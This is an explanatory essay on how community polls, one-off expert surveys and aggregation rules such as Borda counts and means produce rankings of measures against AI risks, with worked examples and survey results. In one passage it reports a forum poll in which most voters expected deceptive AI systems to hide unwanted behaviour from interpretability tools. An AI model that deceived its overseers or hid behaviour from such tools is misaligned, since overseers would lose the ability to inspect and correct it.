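# Ranking Measures Against the Risks of Emerging Technologies: Community Polls, Expert Surveys and Structured Elicitation

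## What a ranking of mitigation measures is and how individual judgements become one list

A ranking of mitigation measures lists possible actions against a risk in order of how well people expect each one to work. A *mitigation measure* is an action, rule or technical safeguard meant to lower the probability or severity of a harm. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), the MIT AI Risk Initiative's catalogue of proposals for reducing the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), similarly defines a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". Typical measures are independent audits of an AI model before its release, reports of accidents and near misses to the authorities, and identity checks on customers who want access to a model that criminals could misuse. Governments, companies and funders want a ranking to help them choose among measures because they cannot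 do everything at once.

With older technologies, researchers can often measure what works instead of asking people what they think works. Doctors assign patients at random to a drug or a placebo, and road engineers compare crashes at a junction before and after a change. This tends to fail with a new technology. Nobody can assign an AI law to half the world's countries at random, and the worst harms are rare or have not happened yet. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a measure halves that chance. The chance of a decade with no disaster is then about 82% without the measure and 90% with it. Because a decade without a disaster is likely either way, it would be weak evidence about whether the measure works.

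The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The experts found a lack of evidence on how far the emerging risks of AI can be mitigated in real-world conditions. They also judged it too early to assess in detail how recent laws in the European Union, South Korea and California have affected actual risks. The same problem arises outside AI. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, a study of threats to New Zealand bays, cites sparse data on both the likelihood and the size of emerging risks as a reason for relying on experts.

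*Expert elicitation* is a planned procedure for obtaining judgements from people with relevant knowledge and recording their uncertainty. Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, describe its results as "a temporary summary of the limited available knowledge", on which policy can be based until better research is available. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, warns against treating it as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

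### Perceived and measured effectiveness

Any such ranking shows *perceived effectiveness*, which is how much people believe a measure would reduce a risk. This can differ greatly from the measure's actual effect, and the difference is easiest to see where that effect has been measured. Goldwert, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*, asked 1,297 Americans to place each of 21 personal climate actions on a scale from 1 (least effective) to 21 (most effective). From each answer they subtracted the action's actual position, taken from a published meta-analysis of carbon savings, so a positive difference meant that the person had overrated the action.

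People greatly overrated efficient appliances and thorough recycling, which rank lowest on the actual scale, and underrated taking one less transatlantic flight and not getting a dog, which rank highest. The errors were in the same direction across political ideology, age, income, education and gender.

The study also covered five collective actions, including voting for pro-climate candidates and attending a march. Goldwert and colleagues gave no correct positions for these because they found no robust estimates of how much such actions reduce emissions. Most rules for emerging technologies present the same problem. People can say how well they think a rule would work, but there is no correct ranking to check their answers against.

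### The parts of a ranking

Every ranking needs a list of measures, a question, some respondents, a format for their answers and a rule that turns the answers into one result. The organisers choose all of these, and each choice can move a measure up or down.

Choosing which measures to list settles much of the ranking before anyone rates them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents and sorted nearly all of them into 23 subcategories. "Testing and auditing" was the most common, with 127 entries. Its researchers stressed that frequently mentioned measures are not necessarily important, and that where they drew the category boundaries affected the counts. No respondent can rate 831 measures, so researchers have to shorten the list. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) started from a literature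 review guided by their own judgement. They then had 15 conference attendees rate an early list of 37 measures, and ended with 27 for the main survey of 76 experts, so any measure dropped earlier could not rank first.

Then the question. Uuk and colleagues asked how far experts agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk from large general-purpose AI models: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and harmful bias. They told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator watched over it. This is a reasonable way to isolate the merit of an idea. It also means that a measure which would collapse under a weak regulator gets the same credit as one that would survive. (Whether to rank by effect alone, or by feasibility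 and cost as well, is a dispute of its own.)

Respondents range from anyone who happens to read a web forum to a panel that the organisers picked name by name.

Designs differ most visibly in their answer format. An organiser can ask people to order the full list from best to worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* points out that this captures much more than a single favourite does, but is hard with a long list because people struggle to distinguish between all the items. It is easier to have people rate each measure separately, say from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the form can include a "don't know" option. The weakness of rating scales is that many measures can receive similar ratings. In some of the risk areas in the survey by Uuk and colleagues, more than half of the experts supported most of the measures, which is encouraging but does little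 to separate them.

Asking respondents to choose their top ten measures forces them to leave some out, but the organiser does not learn how they would rank the ten they chose or the ones they left out.

In pairwise choice, respondents only have to judge which of two measures would work better. The drawback is the number of pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n items. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), an experiment on rating formats, online workers judged ten paintings by stars, by numbers of their own choosing and by pairs. Stars and numbers took ten answers each, while pairs took 45. The 27 measures of Uuk and colleagues would take 351. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) proposes a compromise for when only the top few items matter. Early rounds use quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to identify roughly which items are good. Later rounds use more and more pairwise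 comparisons among the leaders, because comparisons are much better at determining their order.

Some organisers also ask people to predict how everyone else will answer. *SP-Rank* (2026), a dataset of ranked preferences, covers nine combinations of vote and prediction. They range from naming a single favourite, with no prediction, to giving a full ranking and predicting the group's full ranking.

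Finally, respondents can give numbers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts divide probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 risks. The experts did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments add no new AI-specific mitigations, then assuming that pragmatic mitigations are in place. The study covers risks rather than measures, but it shows what numbers can add to a ranking. On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years without new mitigations, and five of those more than 10% even with the pragmatic mitigations. Saeri and colleagues caution that such averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the wording of the severity levels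 could push a risk across the 10% line.

### Order and size

A ranking doesn't show how much more effective one measure is than the next. If a panel ranks audits first, incident reports second and staff training third, the three might cut the risk by 40%, 39% and 38%, or by 40%, 2% and 1%. The difference may not matter to a funder who can pay for only one measure, but a funder deciding whether to add the third needs to know which case holds, and can't learn that from further ranking.

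The share of experts who agree that a measure is effective does not show how large an effect they expect. Uuk and colleagues report that, depending on the risk, 70% to 91% of experts agreed that incident reporting and security information sharing would effectively reduce it. Suppose every expert expects one measure to cut a risk by 5%, while half of them expect another to cut it by 80% and the other half expect it to have no effect. If the experts count 5% as effective, the first measure gets 100% agreement and the second gets 50%, although the average expected cut from the second is eight times as large.

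Even when the judgements are numerical, someone must choose which number to sort by. In the business-as-usual results of Saeri and colleagues, "dangerous capabilities" (AI systems able to deceive, hack or help build weapons, for example) and "competitive dynamics" (developers or states racing each other) tie for first place, with a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5. Sorting by the probability of catastrophe breaks the tie, with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the gap deserves little weight.

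### Nine people and three measures

*Aggregation* is the rule that combines many individual judgements into one result. It gets less attention than the choice of respondents, probably because it looks like arithmetic. An invented example shows how much the result depends on this rule. Nine people estimate the percentage by which each of three measures, A, B and C, would reduce a risk.

| Respondents | A | B | C | Order this implies |
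|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | 50 | 10 | 5 | A, B, C |
| Three people | 5 | 12 | 10 | B, C, A |
| Two people | 5 | 10 | 12 | C, B, A |

The simplest rule counts first choices, as in most elections. A has four, B three and C two, so A wins.

The *Borda count*, named after the eighteenth-century French theorist Jean-Charles de Borda, uses each person's full ranking. With three items, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. A gets 8 points, all from the four people who rank it first. B gets 4 from the first group, 6 from the second and 2 from the third, for a total of 12. C gets 7. B wins because nobody ranks it last.

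Borda's contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet preferred to compare the measures two at a time. Five of the nine people rank B above A, and seven rank B above C, so B beats both and is called the *Condorcet winner*. A also loses to C, by five to four, which makes it the *Condorcet loser* even though it had the most first choices.

The rules so far have used only the orders. The mean also uses the sizes of the cuts, and it puts A back on top, with an average cut of 25%, against 10.7% for B and 8.2% for C. The median, which is the middle of the nine answers when they are sorted by size, puts A last. Five of the nine answers for A are 5%, so its median is 5%, while B and C tie at 10%.

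| Rule | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 4 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Places in the top two | 4 | 9 | 5 | B |
| Borda points | 8 | 12 | 7 | B |
| Pairwise contests won | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Mean estimate (%) | 25 | 10.7 | 8.2 | A |
| Median estimate (%) | 5 | 10 | 10 | B and C |

Nobody changed an answer between one row and the next.

A leads on both first choices and the mean, but only the mean depends on the size of the answers. If the four enthusiasts had said 14 instead of 50, everyone's order would stay the same, and so would the first-choice counts, the Borda points and the pairwise contests. But A's mean would drop to 9%, and B would have the highest mean. A single extreme answer can also shift a mean substantially. If one of the two people who put C first had answered 100 instead of 12, C's mean would rise from 8.2% to 18%, well above B's, again without changing anyone's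 order.

The mean is still a good rule if the nine people are equally credible and the decision-maker wants the largest expected cut in risk. In that case, a four-in-nine chance that A halves the risk is worth a great deal, and the mean reflects this while the median ignores it. If the four share a mistake, perhaps because they all read the same persuasive article, the median or the Borda count is safer. The choice depends on why the group disagrees, which we cannot tell from the numbers alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar conclusion from the theory of voting, that no single method is best in all situations. In its opening example, 21 voters rank four candidates. One candidate wins every pairwise contest and is therefore the Condorcet winner, but another has the most Borda points, and scholars still disagree about which of them ought to win.

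Another option is not to merge the answers. Knol and colleagues include aggregation in the last of their seven steps and call it "possible". For the nine people, the most useful result to publish may well be that four expect A to halve the risk and five expect almost nothing from it. Publishing only the merged figure of 25% would give policymakers an estimate that none of the nine people made, while the split would show them what to investigate next.

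### The same effect in a real survey

Uuk and colleagues asked the same experts to judge measures in two formats, and a different measure came first in each. On the agreement scale, the top measure was incident reporting and security information sharing. When the experts instead chose the ten measures that would work best in combination, almost two-thirds included third-party audits before deployment, more than any other measure. Part of this difference may come from the question, since a good member of a package need not be the best measure on its own. Several measures did well on both lists, including these two, whistleblower protections and risk assessments before deployment, and this is better evidence for them than either list alone.

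Two measures, one giving vetted outside researchers basic access and the other giving them more advanced access, did worse in the top-ten lists than on the agreement scale. Experts may have seen little reason to use two of their ten places on such similar measures, though other explanations would fit. Whoever writes the list can split a measure's support this way by accident, and the nine-person case shows how strong the effect can be. If measure A is split into two near-identical versions and its four supporters divide evenly between them, B wins on first choices with three votes against two for each of the other options.

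To say how much two lists differ, researchers use a *rank-order correlation*, a number from −1 to 1 that says how closely two orderings of the same items agree. Identical orders score 1 and exactly reversed orders score −1. In the most common version, Spearman's, one takes the difference *d* between an item's positions on the two lists, squares it, and adds up the squares for all *n* items. Without ties the formula is

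$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In the nine-person case, first choices give the order A, B, C, and pairwise contests give B, C, A. A moves by two places and the others by one each, so the squares add up to 6 and ρ is 1 − 36/24, or −0.5. Two respectable rules applied to the same answers therefore produce negatively correlated orders, though the exact value means little because the coefficient moves in large jumps when there are only three items. The same calculation can compare experts with lay people, or a group's order with a measured one, if one exists. It ignores the size of the expected effects, so estimated cuts of 50%, 10% and 5% correlate perfectly with estimates of 5%, 1% and 0.5% for the same measures.

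Anyone who publishes a ranking should therefore give the rule for combining answers and the exact question next to the list, and preferably attach the individual answers so that readers can try another rule. A measure can come first in an expert ranking even if most of the experts think it hardly works.

Organisers produce such rankings in five main ways. Some poll an open community, where anyone can answer. Some survey a selected group of experts once. Others use the Delphi method or the related IDEA protocol, in which people answer privately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. A smaller group tests experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to the judgements of those who score better. Others ask forecasters to estimate the probability of the harm, first assuming that a measure is in force and then assuming that it is not. Supporters of the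 five approaches disagree about what to rank measures by, who can tell which measures work, and whether the more structured procedures make a group more accurate.

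## The case for asking an open community

The cheapest way to get a ranking is to post a list on a web forum and ask readers to put it in order. On 30 September 2022, a user of LessWrong, a forum mostly about reasoning and the dangers of AI, posted a list of ways to avert an AI catastrophe. The user asked readers to rank them by their likelihood to "nullify AI risk", whether by making AI systems safe, stopping their development or some other means.

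The author wrote the list alone. Some options gave a very large sum, up to a trillion dollars, to an organisation or to one trusted person, such as the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In others, somebody persuaded prominent people such as Mark Zuckerberg and Xi Jinping, or nearly all AI scientists came to agree that the risk is real, by a given year such as 2025 or 2030. Readers had to imagine that each option had happened and judge which would help most, leaving for later the question of how hard each would be to achieve. They could add options and skip any they thought worthless. The author preferred a ranking without reasons to no ranking.

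One person replied, but did not rank the list. Apart from the trillion dollars, a sum on the scale of buying the chipmaker Nvidia, the respondent thought the only option that mattered was widespread agreement by 2025. They argued that most of the field's problems come from a lack of time, which agreement would relieve, and saw persuading prominent people as just a step towards it. The forum had plenty of readers that day (a post about the war in Ukraine drew 105 comments), but ranking a long list is work that almost nobody took on.

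Some of the order was predictable without a vote. If difficulty is ignored, a trillion dollars is almost certain to rank at least as high as a billion, and agreement by 2025 at least as high as agreement by 2030. Comparisons between different kinds of option, such as money and persuasion, are more informative, but their results depend on the amounts and dates the author chose. The author also left out a gift of $10 million to an organisation, because forum posts suggested that the field was short of talent rather than money. That may have been right, but it was a judgement about what works, made before anyone else could rank the options.

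### Full orders and votes on statements

In 2023 another LessWrong user tried harder to get complete rankings. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and Yudkowsky had called for a permanent international treaty. The user offered five options: carry on as before, adopt the pause, adopt the treaty, look for a compromise between carrying on and the pause, or look for one between the pause and the treaty. The user posted all 120 possible rankings of these options as separate answers and asked each reader to upvote exactly one.

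This format records a complete ranking, but readers could not add a sixth option because that would have raised the number of possible orders from 120 to 720. Very few of the 120 orders seem to have received votes, since five are listed first, out of sequence, and the other 115 follow in numerical order. If each of those five had one vote, a compromise between the pause and the treaty would beat every other option head to head. Five rankings can therefore produce a clear winner, but they are too few to represent a community's view. The user planned to count the ballots later with existing voting software.

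Most forum polls avoid this by asking people to vote on statements one at a time. In *Poll For Topics of Discussion and Disagreement*, a LessWrong thread, readers posted positions and marked whether they agreed with other people's. They added dozens of statements, including that another $1 billion for preventing AI catastrophe would be useful for lobbying in Washington, and that it would be useful for safety researchers' computing budgets. A vote takes seconds, and anyone can add a statement. However, a reader who agrees with both statements about the $1 billion has not said which use is better, and different readers may vote on different statements. The thread was meant to find topics worth arguing about, which didn't require ranking the statements.

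Polis, a program for large group discussions, works in a similar way but also counts votes. Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026) covers a meeting in Oxford where 61 participants cast 551 votes on 20 statements, about nine per person. The program sorted the participants into three opinion groups by how they voted. On one statement, that people should always be able to reach a real person at government services, 97% agreed and nobody disagreed.

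A vote against a statement can be hard to interpret. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good with evidence, whether making AI reliably safe requires action during pretraining, the first and longest phase of a model's training. One respondent objected that no current approach would work. The organisers replied that "disagree" covered both this view and the view that later training is enough. People who think the problem is easier than the statement implies therefore gave the same answer as people who think it is much harder.

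### Speed, missing options and reasons

The economist Robin Hanson defends informal polling in *It's All Data*. With about 24,700 followers on Twitter, he could post a question in a minute and get roughly a thousand answers within hours. The respondents did not represent a wider population, but neither do the volunteers in most laboratory experiments. Hanson's better argument is that someone who keeps polling the same audience can change one word, or wait six months, and see how the answers change.

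In *Twitter Polls*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes how he and another account asked their followers whether people were becoming more or less stable, and got different results. Critics attributed the difference to their audiences. Mowshowitz then posted the other account's exact wording and got mostly the other account's result, so wording explained most of the gap. However, a reader pointed out that followers who knew of the dispute might have voted to produce this result. Anyone who posts a list of AI measures could run the same check for free by posting it on a second forum or with different wording.

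Mowshowitz claims that a biased poll is still evidence to someone who understands how the sample came about. Another reader objected that weak evidence stops mattering once strong evidence on the same question exists. This is a good objection to using a Twitter poll to predict an election, since professional polls exist. It is weaker for measures against risks that have not yet materialised, because strong evidence is usually missing.

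A more distinctive advantage of an open community is that it can restore measures the organisers cut and add ones they never thought of. *Wiki Surveys* describes a format that allows this. The New York City Mayor's Office used it to seek ideas for its sustainability plan from residents who do not come to public meetings. The survey started with 25 ideas, such as requiring all big buildings to make certain energy upgrades. Visitors to a website repeatedly chose the better of two ideas and could add their own for later visitors to judge. Organisers have used the same free software for about 6,000 surveys, with some 300,000 items and 7 million responses.

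The software picks the pairs at random, so each idea's score depends on how often it wins rather than on how many people scrolled past it. Late ideas still get fewer votes than early ones, but the method is fairer than an ordinary thread, where the first options collect votes for longest. One reader of the LessWrong disagreement thread asked for all options to be in before voting began for that reason. Clinicians used the pairwise format in *Global Consensus From Clinicians Regarding Low Back Pain Outcome Indicators*, where a small panel wrote seven starting answers and respondents could add more, partly to limit the researchers' influence on the result.

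An open community can also give reasons for its votes. In July 2026 the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) ran a second set of forum polls, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, in which people could explain their votes in public. One statement held that if animals still exist after the arrival of AI as capable as humans, animal suffering "will not persist". Several respondents disagreed because they took this to mean no suffering at all, which they thought impossible while animals live. The organisers had meant an overwhelming reduction. The numbers alone would not have revealed that people had interpreted the statement in two different ways. Another respondent changed an answer considerably after reading a comment that clarified a question.

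The last argument is that a crowd's mistakes may cancel. The LessWrong user with the 120 orders cited a well-known classroom story in which students guess the number of beans in a jar. The jar held 850 beans, the average guess was 871, and only one student came closer. Averaging works if some people guess far too high and others far too low, with no common tendency. The hope is that the same happens with measures, so that if one reader overrates audits and another underrates them, the average comes out about right.

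### Who answers and what they see first

People choose whether to answer an open poll, so those who do may differ from those who don't. Election polls show how large the resulting error can be, because they can be compared with the actual vote. *Analyzing and Estimating Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls* (2024) examined nearly two thousand polls from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns and found them biased. *Meng’s Big Data Paradox and the Recent Twitter Poll* reports that a presidential poll Elon Musk ran on Twitter in 2024 differed from the consensus of other polls by about 20 to 25 percentage points. Even commercial panels have this problem. Graves (2026) cites a Pew Research Center comparison in which panels that people chose to join had about twice the error of panels recruited at random. In another Pew experiment with volunteers, 12% of adults under 30 said they were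 licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

A large number of answers does not solve this. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed why in 2018. Take a group of *N* people of whom *n* answer. Let σ be the spread of opinion in the group and *c* the correlation between holding an opinion and answering the poll. The poll's average then misses the group's average by

$$\text{error} = c\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}$$

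With Hanson's numbers (1,000 answers from 24,700 followers), the square root is about 4.9. For a yes-or-no question on which the followers split evenly, σ is 0.5. If people on one side are slightly more willing to answer, so that *c* is 0.05, the poll is wrong by 12 percentage points. A random sample of 17 followers would be about as accurate as the 1,000 volunteers.

These points concern how accurately a poll reflects opinion, but a ranking of measures uses opinion only to judge the measures. A forum whose readers are nothing like the public could in principle rank them better than the public would. The quality of the ranking depends on whether respondents make the same mistakes. On a forum about AI risk they may well do so, since many joined because the same essays convinced them.

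Answering in public adds to the problem. The reader who complained about early options also wanted the vote counts hidden, because it was hard not to be swayed by them and by the names of the people voting. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor found a similar effect in *Social influence bias*, a large experiment in which they randomly altered ratings on a news site where users vote on each other's comments. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Because the fake votes were assigned at random, differences in comment quality could not explain the results. An early positive vote made further positive votes 32% more likely, but users tended to correct the fake negative votes. According to The Living Library's *Social influence bias*, a notice of the paper, the positive herding raised final ratings by 25% on average and depended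 on the topic.

If the same holds for lists of AI measures, an option that a friend of its author upvotes in the first minute keeps part of that advantage, while an unlucky early downvote mostly washes out. The size of the effect could differ a lot, because people probably think harder about a policy than about a comment on the news. (Private first answers are the usual remedy, and the Delphi method rests on them.)

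Forum votes are also often ambiguous. People upvote a post because they agree with it, because it is interesting, or because they like the writer. LessWrong now lets users vote separately on a comment's value and on whether they agree with it. An earlier workaround, used in *What are your contrarian views?*, was to have readers upvote the views they did not share, so that unpopular opinions would rise to the top. High scores in that thread therefore indicate disagreement.

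Another weakness is that readers can't try a different rule for combining the answers if organisers never publish a count, which can easily happen with free-text replies. People also have more reason to manipulate a poll if it influences decisions. If a funder announced that the top option on a forum would receive $10 million, people would probably create new accounts to sway the vote. One of Mowshowitz's readers called such polls "anti-inductive", meaning that they get less useful the more people rely on them.

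### Why more answers stop helping

A simple model makes precise the hope that mistakes cancel. Suppose each respondent estimates how much a measure would cut a risk, and each person's error is the sum of two parts. One part is common to the whole community, for example because everyone read the same persuasive essay, and the other is the person's own. If a single person's error has variance *s*² and the errors of any two respondents have correlation *r*, the common part has variance *rs*² and the individual part has variance (1 − *r*)*s*².

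Averaging *n* answers divides the variance of the individual part by *n*, because those errors are independent and partly cancel. It leaves the common part untouched, since everyone has it. The variance of the average is therefore

$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

If *r* is zero, this is *s*²/*n*, so asking a hundred people reduces the variance to a hundredth of what it would be with one. If *r* is 0.3, asking a hundred people reduces the variance only to 0.307*s*², the same as asking 3.3 independent people. The table gives the equivalent number of independent people for other cases.

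| Respondents | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

The ceiling is 1/*r*, however many people answer. Nobody knows *r* for AI measures, because calculating it requires knowing their true effects, so 0.3 is only an illustration. But *r* is unlikely to be close to zero. Even the Americans in the climate study by Goldwert and colleagues shared errors, and they were a far more mixed group than the readers of one forum.

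Worse, an organiser cannot see the shared error in the answers. Suppose a typical person is off by 20 percentage points and *r* is 0.3. The spread among a hundred answers reflects only the individual part of the error, so an organiser who calculates the standard error from it in the usual way gets about 1.7 points, when the true figure is about 11. A large poll with fairly similar answers can therefore look much more precise than it is.

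Shared errors do somewhat less harm to a ranking. If a community overrates every measure by ten points, the order stays the same. The order changes only when the shared mistake concerns particular measures, such as when a forum of writers overrates persuasion. Asking people whose mistakes have different causes also helps. If errors correlate at *r* = 0.3 within each of two communities but are unrelated between them, fifty people from each give about as much information as 6.4 independent people, nearly twice as much as a hundred people from one community. An organiser with time for one more post would do better to put it on a different forum than to advertise the first post harder.

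### Finding options and disagreements

CaML's later report on its polls, *What is the alignment community thinking*, gives a fair idea of what an open community can contribute. It compares 1,444 forum votes on 15 statements with the private answers of 14 researchers to 14 of them, on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). Forum voters agreed most with the statement that compassion should be one of the traits developers give AI systems, with 89% in favour. They were most divided on whether people in AI safety neglect non-human suffering. The comments suggest that this was because those who agreed compared the attention this suffering gets with the moral stakes, while those who disagreed compared it with what most people care about. This is useful to know, and an average near the middle of the scale would not have shown it. Such an average is also ambiguous because CaML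 could not tell neutral respondents from unsure ones.

The two groups leaned in opposite directions on the statement that, at the margin, work on s-risks (outcomes with suffering on an astronomical scale) matters more than work on extinction and similar catastrophes. The forum averaged −1.2 and the researchers +1.2. These averages are poor evidence of a split between amateurs and experts. The researchers' average has a standard error of about 0.9, because there were only 14 of them and they disagreed widely. One commenter also counted about half the panel as working mainly on animals, digital minds or suffering. CaML acknowledged the skew and noted that its forum respondents had selected themselves too.

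The groups also disagreed about interpretability tools, which researchers use to inspect a model's inner workings. Of the forum's voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from these tools. The panel of researchers was almost evenly split, and some answered that it depends on how hard developers train the model against the tools. The votes can't show whether the forum or the panel was wrong, or whether the clarifications that CaML added after the panel had answered changed the question. But they do reveal a disagreement that would affect where interpretability ranks on any list of measures, and one commenter named a condition that researchers could test.

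An open poll is therefore most useful early, while the organisers can still add measures and change the wording. It can reveal options they missed and show where people disagree and why, but it gives little reason to trust that the third-ranked measure works better than the eighth. Uuk and colleagues, for example, could have posted their early list on two or three forums with different readerships in an afternoon.

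## The case for surveying selected experts once

An organiser can choose the respondents rather than let anyone answer, send them all the same questionnaire and collect one private response from each. Uuk and colleagues did this in 2024, in the closest study so far of how effective experts think measures against AI risks would be.

The main advantage over a forum poll is that the organisers know whom they asked, so they can report what share replied and check how those people differ from the rest. AI Impacts, which regularly surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, did this in 2023, according to its *FAQ*. It wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 15% took part. It then looked up details of many who had not. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as researchers in general, and the women who did expected less extreme outcomes,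 good or bad. Since only about one researcher in ten was a woman, AI Impacts could work out that their lower response rate had not changed the results much, a calculation that the organisers of an open poll cannot make.

Selected experts also judge a better list of measures. The organisers take it from published proposals, so somebody has already thought each measure through, and every respondent reads the same descriptions.

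A one-off survey can also leave room for experts to give reasons. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds, which are limits (on a model's abilities, for example) beyond which a developer must take extra precautions. None of the statements addressed whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues concede that the survey may have implied that they are. Some participants questioned that assumption anyway, which they could not have done by ticking boxes.

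### Fifty things AI companies should do

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) is the precursor to the work of Uuk and colleagues. It reports a survey led by Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Schuett's team wrote to 92 experts in universities, civil society and companies trying to build AGI, and 51 replied. Respondents rated 50 statements about what such companies should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The median respondent took 11 minutes.

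On average, 85.2% of the experts supported a statement and 4.6% opposed it. Even the least popular statement, that companies should notify each other before deploying powerful models, had a positive mean score of 0.4. Seven statements reached 98% agreement, including those on third-party audits, risk assessments before deployment and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

These results are strong evidence of broad support but a poor way to rank the measures. Seven statements tie on the share of respondents who agree, and the five highest means are all 1.8 or 1.9. A statement's mean rises by 0.1 if five of the 51 respondents tick "strongly agree" instead of "somewhat agree".

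Schuett's team suspected that abstract wording had increased agreement. They called the result "a feature, not a bug", because others could now turn the popular ideas into detailed standards. The Unjournal commissions public reviews of research, and a reviewer quoted in its *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* asked whether respondents would still back audits or red teaming if these significantly delayed product releases. The question is fair because none of the popular statements included a trade-off. An expert can also think that a company should do something because it is cheap and harmless, without expecting much from it.

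### Twenty-seven measures and four risks

Uuk and colleagues fixed this last problem by asking about effectiveness directly. They invited 303 people with expertise in AI safety or in one of the four risk areas, and 76 completed the form. They excluded the answers of another 29 who started but didn't finish. Twenty-seven measures and four risks make 108 combinations, so fatigue may be one reason those people stopped.

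Three measures stood out: incident reporting and security information sharing, with 70% to 91% agreement; risk assessments before deployment, with 70% to 86% depending on the risk; and third-party audits before deployment, with 62% to 87%.

These ranges show that the order of audits and risk assessments varies among the four risks. For the risk where audits did worst, 62% of the experts backed them, while at least 70% backed risk assessments. For the risk where audits did best, 87% backed them and at most 86% backed risk assessments. The evidence is stronger for the risk where risk assessments led, because their lead of at least eight percentage points is about six of the 76 experts, while audits' one-point lead could be a single expert.

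All three measures also appeared in more than 40% of the packages when the experts chose their ten favourites. However, picking ten of the 27 measures at random would include any given measure 37% of the time, so only a much higher figure, such as the almost two-thirds of experts who chose audits, is clear evidence of support.

People picking from a list also favour items near the top, although the effect seems small. Pew Research Center (2019) compared formats across 21 of its surveys of Americans. The order of the list changed answers by an average of 3 percentage points when people ticked all the items that applied, and by none when they had to answer item by item. Three points is about two of the 76 experts, and organisers can avoid this bias by shuffling the list for each respondent.

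The experts' written comments may be more useful than the exact percentages. In them, the experts stressed outside scrutiny, evaluation before harm occurs and transparency. A government that cannot introduce audits in the form the survey described can still look for another way to let outsiders check a model.

There is some reason to doubt how the 27 measures in the main survey were selected. The 15 workshop attendees who rated the early list of 37 answered a different question from the survey's respondents and ranked the measures differently. Because both the people and the question changed, it is unclear which caused the mismatch, but the mismatch means that the measures dropped between the workshop and the survey were not necessarily the weakest.

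### What 80% agreement means

Agreement scores don't show how large an effect experts expect. They also depend on how large an effect must be to count, and nobody gave the experts a threshold.

Suppose experts call a measure effective if they expect it to cut the risk by at least some amount *t*. Their estimates are spread evenly between 5% and 25% for one measure, and between 0% and 60% for another. If *t* is 5%, all of them call the first measure effective and 92% call the second effective. If *t* is 20%, those shares fall to 25% and 67%, so the ranking reverses although no expert has changed an estimate. In a real survey, each person uses a different *t*, so a high agreement score can come from a large expected effect, from little disagreement about a small one, or from respondents who set a low *t*.

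The question told experts to assume legal force, good execution and a competent regulator, so the percentages are opinions about measures at their best, as Uuk and colleagues acknowledge. These assumptions probably favour some measures more than others. Incident reporting depends on companies admitting to failures that nobody else may know about, so it would be much less effective under a weak regulator, whereas a published document is easier for outsiders to check.

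Uuk and colleagues also asked whether each measure was technically feasible, which could have corrected for some of this. But at least 91% of the experts said yes for each of the 27 measures, so the results differ by at most nine percentage points and hardly separate the measures. The question also didn't cover political or commercial obstacles, which tend to be the serious doubts about a rule for AI companies.

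### Whom the organisers invite

Only six respondents (7.9%) in the survey by Uuk and colleagues worked in industry, which the team acknowledges as a limitation. Industry staff have a stake in the answer, but they also know best how a rule works in practice inside a company. They are scarce in larger panels too. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, nine experts said they worked for a frontier AI company.

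The 2023 survey gives some idea of how much this matters, because 25 of its 51 respondents worked at AI companies. They agreed with the statements more than any other group, though they might have been expected to resist new obligations. Their mean was 1.54, against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics.

A difference in the overall level would not change the ranking, but the sectors also seem to have disagreed about particular measures. Company staff gave a mean of 1.2 to companies scrutinising one another's models and 0.5 to notifying a government before deployment. Academics ranked the two in the opposite order, with means of 0.3 and 1.5. With only 13 academics, neither difference between the sectors is statistically significant, so this is a hint at most, but it is still a reason to publish results by sector whenever the sample allows it.

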